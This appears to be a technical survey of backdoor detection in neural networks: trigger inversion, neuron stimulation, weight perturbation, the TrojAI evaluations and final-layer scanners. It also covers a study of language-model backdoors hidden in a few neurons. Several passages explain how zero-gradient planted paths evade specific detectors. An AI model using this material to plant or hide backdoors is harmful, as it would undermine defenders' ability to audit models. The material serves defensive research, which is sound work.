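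Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 network, looking for a pattern that would make the network classify planes as dogs. The patterns Neural Cleanse found were large and faint, with many mask values between 0 and 0.1. One changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of images. When pixels were removed from it, its success rate began to fall quickly once fewer than about 150 remained. Tao and colleagues' own method found a 39-pixel pattern that worked on 83% of images.

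Pixel removes the mask and gives each pixel value two variables, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening. The change to the pixel is

½ · (tanh(b₊) + 1) · M − ½ · (tanh(b₋) + 1) · M,

where M is the largest possible pixel value. The search then limits the result to the valid range. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so each term is close to either zero or the maximum over most of its range. This encourages the search to leave most pixels alone and change a few strongly. A similar sum of tanh functions penalises the size of the pattern.

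To compare the two methods, Tao and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around the best solution. The Neural Cleanse surface had several separate dips, while theirs sloped down along a single valley. Two directions are a very small sample of a space with thousands, but the searches themselves also gave better results:

- For all pairs of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 network, the average success rate was 78.2%, compared with 65.5% for Neural Cleanse. When they trimmed the Neural Cleanse patterns to the same number of pixels, their success rate fell to 39.8%.
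- For eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the patterns changed between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62% of images on average. Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 pixels, about half the image, and reached 42%. It also took about twice as long.

These tests used clean networks, so they measure how well the method searches, not how well it detects backdoors. A better search also finds smaller patterns for clean classes, so detection improves only if the difference in size between those patterns and the target class's pattern grows. On 300 TrojAI networks, replacing the search inside K-Arm raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, from close to 90%.

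The improvement was much clearer for WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. Across four datasets, Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while Pixel detected all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues think the networks had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate.

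Changing the variables does not change the network's output for any image. By the chain rule, the gradient for b₊ is still g multiplied by another number, so it is zero wherever g is zero. Pixel can avoid points where the mask would stall the search, but it cannot produce a gradient where the network itself has none. It also remains vulnerable to a small radius. On the BadNets version with a smaller radius, its AUC is 80.2%, about the same as Neural Cleanse's on the ordinary version.

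### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A search can detect a backdoor without recovering the planted trigger, as the Trojan Attack networks showed. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that many different patterns can produce the same internal state as the planted trigger. They average a network's internal features over clean images, then over the same images with the trigger, and call the direction from the first average to the second the backdoor direction.

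In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% after 60% of the distance and almost 100% at the end. A gradient search needs this kind of gradual rise, but the experiment changed internal features directly, so it does not show that changes to pixels can produce the same smooth path.

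Abad and colleagues then searched for a separate perturbation for each image that would raise the target class's probability and move the features along the backdoor direction. With changes of up to 32/255 per pixel value, these perturbations worked on 92% to 100% of images in CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with four kinds of backdoor. But a standard search that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well, at 94% to 100%.

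As Abad and colleagues point out, a high success rate does not prove that a pattern uses the backdoor. Targeted perturbations can also fool clean networks, especially when the search can tailor them to each image. Their main results cover only backdoored networks, so it is difficult to tell how much the backdoor helped. Their method also cannot be a first test for an unknown backdoor, because computing the direction requires the original trigger.

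A search without a target class would have missed the backdoor. When the search accepted any perturbation that changed the prediction, the backdoor's target class was among the least common results. The search crossed the nearest class boundary, which for most images led to some other class.

The difference between the planted trigger and the wider behaviour matters most after a repair. Two repair methods reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 7% and 21%, but new perturbations still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Some of these perturbations may exploit ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor. Even so, a low success rate for the original trigger alone does not show that a repair has removed the backdoor.

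### How many queries a search needs

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study how many queries a defender needs for functional recovery, which means finding any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Each query applies one candidate trigger to one image and returns the predicted class, without gradients.

Random sampling provides a simple baseline. If a share ρ of all candidates works, the defender can find one with a probability of at least 1 − δ by trying

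(1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)

candidates, each on enough images to measure its success rate reliably. Suppose that working candidates succeed on at least 90% of images and all others on at most 50%, and that the defender accepts a 5% risk of failure. If one candidate in 100 works, the formulas call for 369 candidates and 129 images each, or about 48,000 queries. If one in 1,000 works, they call for about 583,000.

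A backdoor could have a tiny effective radius and still be easy to find if many patterns unrelated to the planted trigger also activate it. The effective radius covers only the neighbourhood of the planted trigger, while the share ρ includes every working candidate.

A defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers can do much better than random sampling, but this depends on what failed attempts reveal. Hwang and Seok construct two families of H possible networks. The defender knows the family but not which of its networks they have. There are H candidate triggers, and exactly one works on each network. For any given candidate, the same number of networks return each class in both families, but the families differ in which networks return which class.

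In the fast family, the class that a failed trigger produces can rule out about half of the remaining networks, while in the slow family a failed trigger may rule out only one. The table gives the worst-case number of queries. The last column applies when the defender learns only whether the network predicted the target class.

| Possible networks | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, target class or not |
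|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

For larger families, the numbers are log₂(2H/3), H/3 − 1 and H − 1. Hwang and Seok also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to reproduce both families at the three sizes in the table. All 6,048 responses matched the design, so the same query counts apply to these trained networks.

In these families, finding a working trigger also identifies the network, because no two networks share a trigger. Hwang and Seok therefore construct a variant in which two triggers work on each network and each trigger works on two networks. With 48 networks, the worst case falls from 5 to 4 queries in the fast family, from 15 to 8 in the slow one, and from 47 to 23 when the defender learns only whether the target class appeared. The defender can stop once one trigger works on every network not yet ruled out, without knowing which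 of those networks is the real one or which trigger the attacker planted.

These results do not directly cover Neural Cleanse, which also uses gradients and does not start with a known list of possible networks. A gradient can provide much more information than a class label, but only if the gradient depends on the trigger. When the switch is closed, neither the label nor the input gradient depends on the trigger, so a defender who uses only these two signals may have to rule out candidates one by one.

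## Probing neurons and weights instead of the input

A defender with white-box access can set any neuron to any value, change any weight and read every hidden feature, as well as feed in images and differentiate the output. They may therefore see what a trojan subnetwork does before they know its trigger. The main question for a path with one neuron per layer is whether this gets round the closed gate or only postpones the problem.

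### Setting one neuron by hand

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a successful backdoor needs at least one neuron that can push the output towards the target class on its own. It runs a clean image through the network, picks a neuron and keeps the other neurons in that layer at the values they had for that image. It then sets the chosen neuron to a series of values and records how each class's score changes.

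Write Z(t, x) for the score of class t on image x, and Z(t, x, v) for the score after the defender has set the neuron to v. The neuron's lift for class t is

lift(t) = min over images x of [max over v of Z(t, x, v) − Z(t, x)],

where the images come from classes other than t. Taking the minimum excludes neurons that raise a class only on some images. ABS ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest lifts, because a neuron for an ordinary feature often helps several classes. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, a harmless neuron raised two classes by similar amounts, while the compromised neuron raised only one.

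A neuron can also raise the score of a single class because it responds to a real feature of that class. For each of the top candidate neurons, ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that activates it, and reports a backdoor only if the pattern makes the network classify images of other classes as the suspected target.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, using one image per class. The detection rate was above 90% in most settings. They also showed how a hint from inside the network can help a trigger search. In a network where a yellow rectangle triggered the class "airplane", Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a wing-like pattern, depending on the random seed.

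The first stage of ABS is almost perfectly suited to detecting a DFBA path. In the earlier worked example, where the amplification is 1,000, setting the switch's activation to 0.05 by hand adds 50 points to the target class's score on every image and leaves the other classes' scores unchanged. The closed ReLU does not block this effect because the test makes a finite change to the activation rather than taking a derivative.

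Choosing how high to set the neuron is difficult in practice. The target score rises linearly with the neuron's value, so the size of the increase depends on the range of values the defender tries. Clean images can't guide the choice of range because the neuron is always at 0 on them. With this much amplification, though, almost any range would make the neuron stand out.

### ABS in the TrojanZoo benchmark

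In the TrojanZoo tests, ABS gave the target class an index above 2 for all seven attacks Pang and colleagues tested it on. The table compares ABS with Neural Cleanse. Overlap again measures how closely the recovered mask matches the real one.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse index | ABS index | Neural Cleanse overlap | ABS overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.02 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 4.16 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
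| Reflection as trigger | 2.48 | 4.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Trigger in random positions | 2.44 | 15.55 | undefined | undefined |
| Latent Backdoor (designed to survive retraining) | 2.12 | 2.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial embedding (hides differences in features) | 2.67 | 8.45 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Trigger and model optimised together | 1.66 | 3.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| TrojanNet | 0.04 | not applicable | 0 | not applicable |

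ABS was better at detecting backdoors than at recovering triggers. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because ABS reconstructs the trigger from the single most abnormal neuron, while the network may have spread the trigger over several. A trojan that runs through only one neuron would not cause this problem. ABS's recovered triggers overlapped more with the true triggers than Neural Cleanse's did for Latent Backdoor and the jointly optimised attack. Pang and colleagues think these two attacks tend to concentrate the trigger in a few neurons.

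Other tests of ABS are less favourable. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *CatchBackdoor* that ABS missed adversarial embedding on all seven of their network architectures, although its index for this attack in TrojanZoo was 8.45. They counted a detection only if the reconstructed triggers sent more than half of the images to one class, so the poor trigger recovery may explain part of the disagreement.

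TrojanNet has no ABS index because it leaves the original network intact and adds a separate module. Scanning the original network's neurons can change only that network's output, so none of those neurons can trigger the backdoor.

A defender can include the module's own neurons in the scan, but most of them fit ABS's assumption badly. Tang and colleagues trained the module to distinguish 4,368 triggers with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, so each trigger must correspond to a combination of neurons. The exceptions are the output neurons, each of which belongs to one target class. Raising one from 0 to 1 adds 7 points to that class's score in the merge layer, while the host can give any class at most 3, so the model would predict that class for every image.

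The module also uses sigmoids, whereas the exact version of ABS relies on ReLU networks consisting of straight pieces joined at turning points. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ABS raises many false alarms on networks whose neurons send binary pulses and have no such turning points. Sigmoids vary smoothly, though, so trying a range of values should still work.

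### From a suspicious neuron back to an image

Stimulating a neuron shows what it can do, but not whether any image can activate it. To find that out, the defender has to go back to the pixels, where the closed gate can be a problem again.

Tang and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in selected layers. Their method, activation maximisation, starts from an input x of all zeros and minimises

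γ · |x| − f(x)²,

where f(x) is the neuron's output, |x| is the total size of the input pattern and γ is 0.01. They expect a trojan neuron to need a much smaller pattern than an ordinary one.

The search has to target a single neuron so that the host network does not contribute to the gradient. The gradient of one neuron includes only the paths from the pixels to that neuron, whereas the gradient of a class score also includes paths through the host. For a neuron inside TrojanNet, all of the paths start at the same 16 pixels. The defender can try every neuron, so they do not need to know in advance which ones belong to the trojan subnetwork.

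The only evidence for this method is the pattern mentioned earlier, which revealed the trigger's position, and Tang and colleagues call that result preliminary. They report no pattern sizes for ordinary neurons, no threshold and no detection rate. Small patterns are also normal in the early layers of a convolutional network. A first-layer neuron with a 3×3 filter receives input from only nine pixel positions, so its pattern cannot cover more than nine. A defender would therefore have to compare neurons within a layer and then check whether the patterns control the prediction.

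Even with the host network removed, the four-pixel switch has zero output and zero gradient on an all-zero input. Only the size penalty then acts on the input x, so a search that starts there stays at zero. The second stage of ABS has the same problem if it tries to raise the switch's output starting from a clean image.

The defender can solve this by maximising z, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, instead of the neuron's output. Here z is the sum of the four corner pixels minus 3.9. Its gradient with respect to each corner pixel is 1, even when all four are black. This outweighs the penalty of 0.01, so the search turns all four white. The defender must also drop the square from the formula. At z = −3.9, raising z² means making z more negative, so the search would move away from the trigger.

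For DFBA's first-layer switch, this gives the same pattern a defender can read directly from the signs of the weights. It could be more useful for subnet replacement, where only the last hidden neuron of the path has to be inactive on clean images. If the path's earlier channels are active, they pass a gradient from z back to the pixels, and the host contributes nothing to it.

### Searching among hidden features

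FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, searches for triggers in hidden features instead of pixels. It splits the network, normally after the last convolutional layer, into a part that turns an image into features and a part that turns those features into class scores. The idea is that a backdoor works whatever else is in the image, so changing a few features should be enough to force the target class while the other features keep their values.

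In the simplest version, the defender looks for a feature mask m and feature values t that minimise

ℓ(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), target class), where a = A(x) for clean images x.

If t can take any value, this resembles running ABS on several neurons at once. The search could set the path's feature to the value it has with the trigger, without having to find pixels that open the gate. But hidden features have no natural range, as pixel brightness does, and an arbitrary t might not correspond to any possible image.

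FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, to make small changes to images. The method defines t as the average of the masked features of the changed images. It limits how far F may alter an image, how much the masked features may vary between images and how much of the feature layer the mask may cover (5% by default). FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the resulting trigger works on more than 80% of images.

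The mask is large enough to cover a one-channel path. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 4×4 values, or 8,192 features, so a 5% mask covers about 410 features and a single channel has 16. The path also fits the assumption that the backdoor's features are independent of the others. However, t is tied to real images, so the path's entries in t stay at 0 as long as F's images leave DFBA's switch closed. The gradient that should improve F has to pass back through that switch, so the constraint that keeps the features realistic also brings back the problem of the flat gate.

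FeatureRE does well on backdoors learned in training. Its average detection accuracy in the main tests was 93%, and on CIFAR-10 it detected 19 of 20 networks whose trigger changes from image to image, while ABS detected 3. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored networks to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. Those networks were also less accurate on clean inputs, at 87.36% compared with 94.34% for BadNets.

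Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *BAN* that FeatureRE detected only 14 of 20 ResNet-18 networks backdoored with BadNets, whereas it had detected all 20 in the original tests. They argue that FeatureRE relies too much on backdoor features being very different from ordinary ones, and that BadNets features differ less than those of more recent attacks.

### Disturbing the weights

Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, changes the network's weights instead of the input images. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, using gradients to choose the δ and ξ, within a fixed limit, that most increase the error on clean images. The resulting errors should be spread over many classes in a clean network but concentrated in the target class in a backdoored one, because the backdoor makes images easy to misclassify as that class.

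The result varied a lot between runs, so BAN adds a second step. It uses a mask to find a small set of features in the last hidden layer that is enough for correct predictions, removes those features, and checks which classes the perturbed network assigns to the images. Removing them makes little difference to clean networks but causes many more errors in backdoored ones.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored networks for each combination of three architectures and five attacks, plus 20 clean networks per architecture. The attacks all inserted their backdoors through training. BAN's average detection accuracy was 97.22%, compared with 72.5% for FeatureRE and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse, and it raised no false alarms on the 60 clean networks.

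A closed switch is a much harder case. Suppose the limit on δ and ξ is 0.3. The four-pixel switch has a bias of −3.9, and the most favourable disturbance raises it to −2.73. On an image with black corners, the corner pixels are 0, so the switch stays closed whatever δ is. The disturbance can open the switch only on images whose corner pixels add up to more than 2.1, since 2.1 · 1.3 = 2.73. The search also has no gradient to guide it towards that disturbance. The second step cannot help, since removing other features does not raise a feature that is at 0.

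Perturbing neurons or weights is much more likely to expose the trojan if its gate leaks. Suppose a path of 15 neurons in a row, without biases, adds 0.2 to the target score on a clean image. Raising every weight on the path by 30% multiplies its output by 1.3¹⁵, or about 51, so it then adds about 10 points. BAN limits the perturbation of each neuron separately, so the change allowed on the path does not shrink in a larger host network, although the host's own scores change too.

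*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related removal method, which retrains a backdoored network to do badly on clean images and adds up how much each neuron's weights change. In networks with trained backdoors, the neurons that changed most were usually also the ones that changed most when the network was made to unlearn the trigger. The method therefore resets many of the most-changed weights to zero. But retraining on clean images leaves a closed DFBA switch unchanged, so the switch would rank last and survive the reset.

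### Following influential neurons

CatchBackdoor looks for a chain of influential neurons instead of a single one. It defines a neuron's contribution as the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's average activation. In each layer it selects the neurons with the largest contributions, three by default, and links them into a path. Starting from a clean image or random noise, it repeatedly changes the input to increase these contributions. Jin and colleagues expect the path to settle on the one the trigger uses, whatever the starting image. CatchBackdoor then uses the path's gradient with respect to the pixels to construct a candidate trigger for each image. It reports a backdoor if the model assigns more than 50% of the changed images to one class.

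Across seven architectures and up to 11 attacks, the average share of images that changed to the target class was always above 50%, with a low of 54.8% for one attack. On CIFAR-10, the method also detected BadNets with a 22×22 trigger, which covers almost half the image, while Neural Cleanse failed on triggers of 10×10 and larger.

CatchBackdoor measures a neuron's contribution with a gradient, which limits its use against DFBA's narrow path. When DFBA's switch is at 0, the later neurons on the path are at 0 too, and standard software treats the derivative of a ReLU at exactly 0 as 0. The switch's contribution on a clean image is therefore zero, even though setting it to 0.05 by hand would change the prediction. The last neuron on the path feeds the target score directly, so it can still have a large contribution and appear among the top three. But CatchBackdoor then has to differentiate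 back to the pixels to construct a trigger, and the zero derivatives along the path block that step.

A leaky path would probably be easier to find, but a single neuron was not always enough for trained backdoors. CatchBackdoor could not produce effective triggers for adversarial embedding when it followed one neuron per layer instead of three. Jin and colleagues conclude that several neurons produce this backdoor together. Following more neurons than necessary takes longer and brings in irrelevant ones.

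### The cost of scanning every neuron

Pang and colleagues measured about 1,900 seconds per network for ABS, which scans neurons, and about 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, which scans classes. The times are similar even though a network with ten classes may have thousands of neurons, because testing one value of a neuron takes only a forward pass through the later layers and shows the effect on all classes at once, whereas Neural Cleanse needs a long optimisation for every class.

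Some invented but plausible numbers show how the costs grow:

| Method | Calculation | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, 10 classes | 10 classes × 1,000 steps × 32 images | 320,000 forward and backward |
| Neural Cleanse, 1,000 classes | 1,000 classes × 1,000 steps × 32 images | 32 million forward and backward |
| One neuron at a time | 4,000 neurons × 10 values × 10 images | 400,000 partial forward |
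| Two neurons at a time | 8 million pairs × 100 combinations × 10 images | 8 billion partial forward |

With 1,000 classes, stimulation has a clear advantage only if the defender uses few images. One image per class would require 40 million partial passes. ABS also needs a trigger search for its top candidates, but activation maximisation needs one for every neuron, or 4,000 searches here compared with 10 for Neural Cleanse.

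The exact version of ABS is too slow for routine use, and scanning a ResNet with it took hours. Each layer can add new turning points, so in the worst case their number grows as Nᵏ for k layers of N neurons. The practical version tries selected values and adds more wherever the scores do not lie on a straight line.

Having to test pairs of neurons instead of single neurons is the more serious limit, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may fail if a backdoor needs several neurons together. A trojan subnetwork can be wide in most layers without causing this problem, as long as it narrows to one neuron in at least one layer before the output. A path with one neuron per layer is therefore the easiest case for stimulation, and it is one of the hardest for an input gradient.

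BAN uses gradients to choose a disturbance to all neurons at once, so it does not have to loop over neurons or classes. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it took 56 seconds, compared with 298 for FeatureRE. Its reliance on gradients also means that a closed gate can defeat it.

### Tests on small planted components

The argument that stimulating neurons should expose a one-neuron path is based on how the path works rather than on a direct experiment. ABS, FeatureRE, BAN and CatchBackdoor were all developed on backdoors learned through training or retraining. Cao and colleagues did not test any of them against DFBA, and TrojanZoo has no ABS result for TrojanNet. Researchers have tried FeatureRE on Sparse Backdoor, a planted component with a proof about detection, but FeatureRE does not stimulate neurons directly.

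A defender could test this directly and fairly simply by setting each neuron in the DFBA networks to a range of values and seeing where the switch ranks among the host's neurons. The same test on clean networks would show how often an ordinary neuron looks equally suspicious. Repeating the second stage of ABS with the neuron's output and then with its weighted sum would show whether the closed ReLU prevents the search from recovering the trigger.

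The closest recent test, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), examines language-model backdoors that occupy fewer than ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Each of these neurons stays nearly inactive on ordinary text and promotes one token of the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears. A scan of the layer's weights flagged 91.43% of 35 altered models and 9.68% of 31 clean ones. Zeng and colleagues also gave whole models to two AI systems, which could inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.81% of the altered models and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.14%, and each wrongly flagged at most 2% of the clean ones. But GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on almost all the clean models.

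Zeng and colleagues did not test stimulating neurons one at a time. This looks feasible, since one of their models has only about 12,000 neurons in the last layer and each altered neuron directly affects the output. However, ordinary neurons in that layer can also make particular tokens more likely, so a defender would need to know how strong this effect normally is before treating a large increase as evidence of a backdoor.

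## Trigger search against weight inspection in large trials

Most of the tests so far covered tens or hundreds of networks, usually trained by the people who had built the detector. Two sets of tests were much larger. TrojAI ran detectors on thousands of models that the detectors' developers could not see, and DFBScanner, which examines only a network's final layer, was tested by its developers on more than 5,000 backdoored networks. Trigger search looks stronger than weight inspection in much of the TrojAI evidence but far weaker in the DFBScanner evidence. A likely reason is that weight inspection depends heavily on how many comparable models the defender already has.

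### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI started in 2020 and ran in rounds, each focused on one kind of task. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

A typical round had three sets of models. The research teams received the first set with labels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, kept the second set on its own machines and ran the teams' detectors there, without a network connection or the developers present. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so they could tune it to the hidden models. NIST used the third set, also hidden, to check for such tuning.

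Each detector returned a probability that a model had a trojan. TrojAI first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. A detector that was 90% sure of the wrong answer scored 2.3 on that model, while one that was 99.9% sure scored 6.9. Teams capped their probabilities to limit this penalty. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A defender cannot work out from a high AUC where to set the threshold for a single suspect model.

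The organisers built the early image classifiers using traffic signs placed on street scenes, with coloured polygons as triggers. A network could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and the training data often included correctly labelled images that showed a trigger under the wrong conditions. The organisers also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that fewer clean models would look suspicious.

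### Trigger inversion in the rounds

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Their results cover 17 of the programme's 27 datasets. The best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds. In the two object-detection rounds, it was 0.96 and 0.93.

The list is somewhat too broad. It includes two reinforcement-learning rounds in which the gradient-based detector did not search for a trigger. The detectors in the language-model round looked for the attacker's output text or for memorised sequences.

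In the first object-detection round, a detector had 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a search designed for object detectors, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It starts with the pairs of classes that look most promising and drops image regions that respond weakly.

K-Arm does something similar for image classifiers. It runs a few optimisation steps for one class, then chooses the next class partly at random and partly by how small each class's trigger mask is and how fast it is shrinking. In one TrojAI network, the target class still had a larger mask than many clean classes after several rounds of optimisation, but it eventually stood out. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than methods that run the full search for every class.

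Ex-Ray adds a check for false alarms. It compares the internal features that a recovered trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the trigger's source and target classes. If they largely overlap, it treats the trigger as an ordinary weakness of the network. Adding this check raised the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

Neural Cleanse shares most of the remaining limitations that Reese and colleagues list. The trigger must be consistent and small, at least in the network's features, the search is slow, and several triggers for one class can interfere with it. The method also needs careful tuning and can perform poorly when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Reese and colleagues do not list gradients that are exactly zero as a limitation.

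### Weight analysis on the same rounds

The TrojAI teams that analysed weights mostly trained a second model to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. One team summarised each layer with figures such as its largest weight, average weight and singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Another selected the 25 most informative weight arrays, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and used those weights as inputs to a logistic regression.

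The table shows the best AUC reported for each approach. The teams did not always say which models they tested on, so small differences mean little. Reese and colleagues list the two malware results under trigger inversion without describing the search that produced them.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
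| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Neither approach is better in every trial. The most informative comparison is between the two object-detection rounds. The 2022 round used one dataset and two architectures, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The 2023 round used several datasets and more architectures, and the logistic regression fell from 0.96 in the earlier round to between 0.51 and 0.56. The ODSCAN paper says that the simpler 2022 round favoured detectors trained on other models, which fits these results.

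The order of the neurons also matters. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but changes where those weights appear in the file. If two networks start training from different random weights, the 500th weight in one has no particular relationship to the 500th in the other.

Sorting the weights within each array removes this problem but discards their positions. On networks from another competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random weights, and from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 networks. But TrojAI's later networks typically started from the same pretrained weights, so the positions of their weights already matched. On the ResNets in the September 2022 round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

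Weight analysis was much faster than trigger search. One team's detector took 9 to 50 minutes to process all the models in a round, except for the 2023 object-detection round, which took 34 hours. But weight analysis produces only a score, not a trigger that the defender can test.

Weight inspection also became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, but they caution that the classifier also has to learn more statistics from the same number of examples. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models got larger.

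### What the TrojAI scores mean for planted components

From the organisers' account, none of the rounds appears to have contained a compact planted component. The organisers describe training on poisoned data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing model. They also discuss editing the weights of language models directly, but do not say that any round used such edits. They excluded changes to the architecture because a buyer could find these by checking the network's design.

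The scores for trigger inversion therefore should not be applied to a path like DFBA's. Backdoors learned from poisoned data usually have some gradient for the search to follow. TrojAI's conditional triggers limited when a backdoor worked, but nothing forced the networks to learn a path that is completely inactive without the trigger. The organisers also tried to make the models resist adversarial examples, which may have helped trigger inversion by leaving fewer ordinary patterns for a search to settle on.

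The scores for weight analysis are hard to transfer for a different reason. A classifier trained on poisoned networks learns to detect the differences that poisoned training makes. A planted path changes few weights, possibly by a lot, so it barely changes an average over a whole layer. It could noticeably change the layer's largest weight, but a classifier trained without examples of such networks may not associate that change with a backdoor.

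### Why backdoors tend to mark the final layer

One TrojAI team found a sign of trojans that can be checked without a collection of trojaned models. Each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, and the row for the target class often has an unusually large sum. The team tested for this outlier with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For invented row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, Q is 1.8/2.1, or about 0.86, which is high for five values.

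Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look for a wider range of traces in the same place. Their detector is DFBScanner. The final layer calculates the score of class k as

z(k) = w(k) · f + b(k),

where f is the list of features from the previous layer, w(k) is the row of weights for class k and b(k) is its bias. Suppose the trigger changes the features of an image from f to f + δ. For the backdoor to work with a margin of Δ, the target class t must beat every other class j:

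[w(t) − w(j)] · (f + δ) + b(t) − b(j) > Δ.

Moving the clean image's part to the right-hand side gives

[w(t) − w(j)] · δ > Δ + (the lead of class j over class t on the clean image).

If a stop sign leads the target class by 8 points and the margin is 2, the trigger's effect on the features must shift the scores by more than 10 points toward the target class. Raising b(t) also reduces the lead, but it does so on clean images too, so the accuracy test limits how far b(t) can be raised.

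Training on poisoned data pushes the weights in this direction. For a triggered image with the attacker's label, the gradient of the loss with respect to w(t) is (p − 1) · f̂, where f̂ is the image's features and p is the probability of the target class. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each step adds a positive multiple of f̂ to w(t). If the features come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so the weights on all active features rise.

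A backdoor does not always increase the average weight. In one ResNet-18 whose trigger was a second image blended into the input, the backdoor mainly raised the target class's bias. In other networks, the average weight was normal but the distribution of weights had an unusual tail. DQ, a test based only on the average weight, caught 64.08% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 11.43% of clean ones in Yu, Fang and colleagues' comparison.

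### How DFBScanner combines its indicators

DFBScanner calculates 62 indicators for each class. Twelve are basic numbers, including the average weight, the spread of the weights, the L2 norm of the weight row, the bias and the row's similarity to the rows of other classes. For each basic number, four more indicators measure how far the class lies from the others, such as its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The last two are further combinations of weight and bias.

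Not every indicator helps on every network. The developers chose a useful subset by testing on networks known to be clean or backdoored, and their best version uses a separate subset for each architecture and dataset. DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators to get one score per class. It compares this list of scores with the average list from clean networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions.

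Suppose the clean average is 0.5 for each of ten classes. A network with nine scores of 0.5 and one of 1.0 has a similarity of 0.965. A clean network with five scores of 0.45 and five of 0.55 has a similarity of 0.995. With a threshold of 0.98, DFBScanner would flag only the first network and name its highest-scoring class as the target.

### DFBScanner and head probing

In the same month, a largely overlapping group described HTell in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). HTell feeds random features into the network's head (the final layer or last few layers) and checks whether one class receives an unusually high probability. For most networks with non-negative features, each random feature lies between 0 and 1. For networks with positive and negative features, HTell draws the random features from a normal distribution, with a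 width based on how the network responds to random images.

The two methods look for related traces. If the head is a single layer and the random features are uniform between 0 and 1, a class's average score is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. With 512 features, raising each of the class's weights by 0.02 increases its average score by about 5 points. HTell can also examine heads with several layers, where a class's weights in the last layer may reveal less on their own.

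| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored and clean networks in the main test | 4,320 and 382 | 4,850 and 426 |
| Backdoored networks detected | 97.22% | 99.03% |
| Clean networks flagged | 4.19% | 2.11% |
| Time per network | about 1 ms on a CPU | about 13 ms on a GPU |
| DFBA networks detected | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Bit-flip networks detected | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

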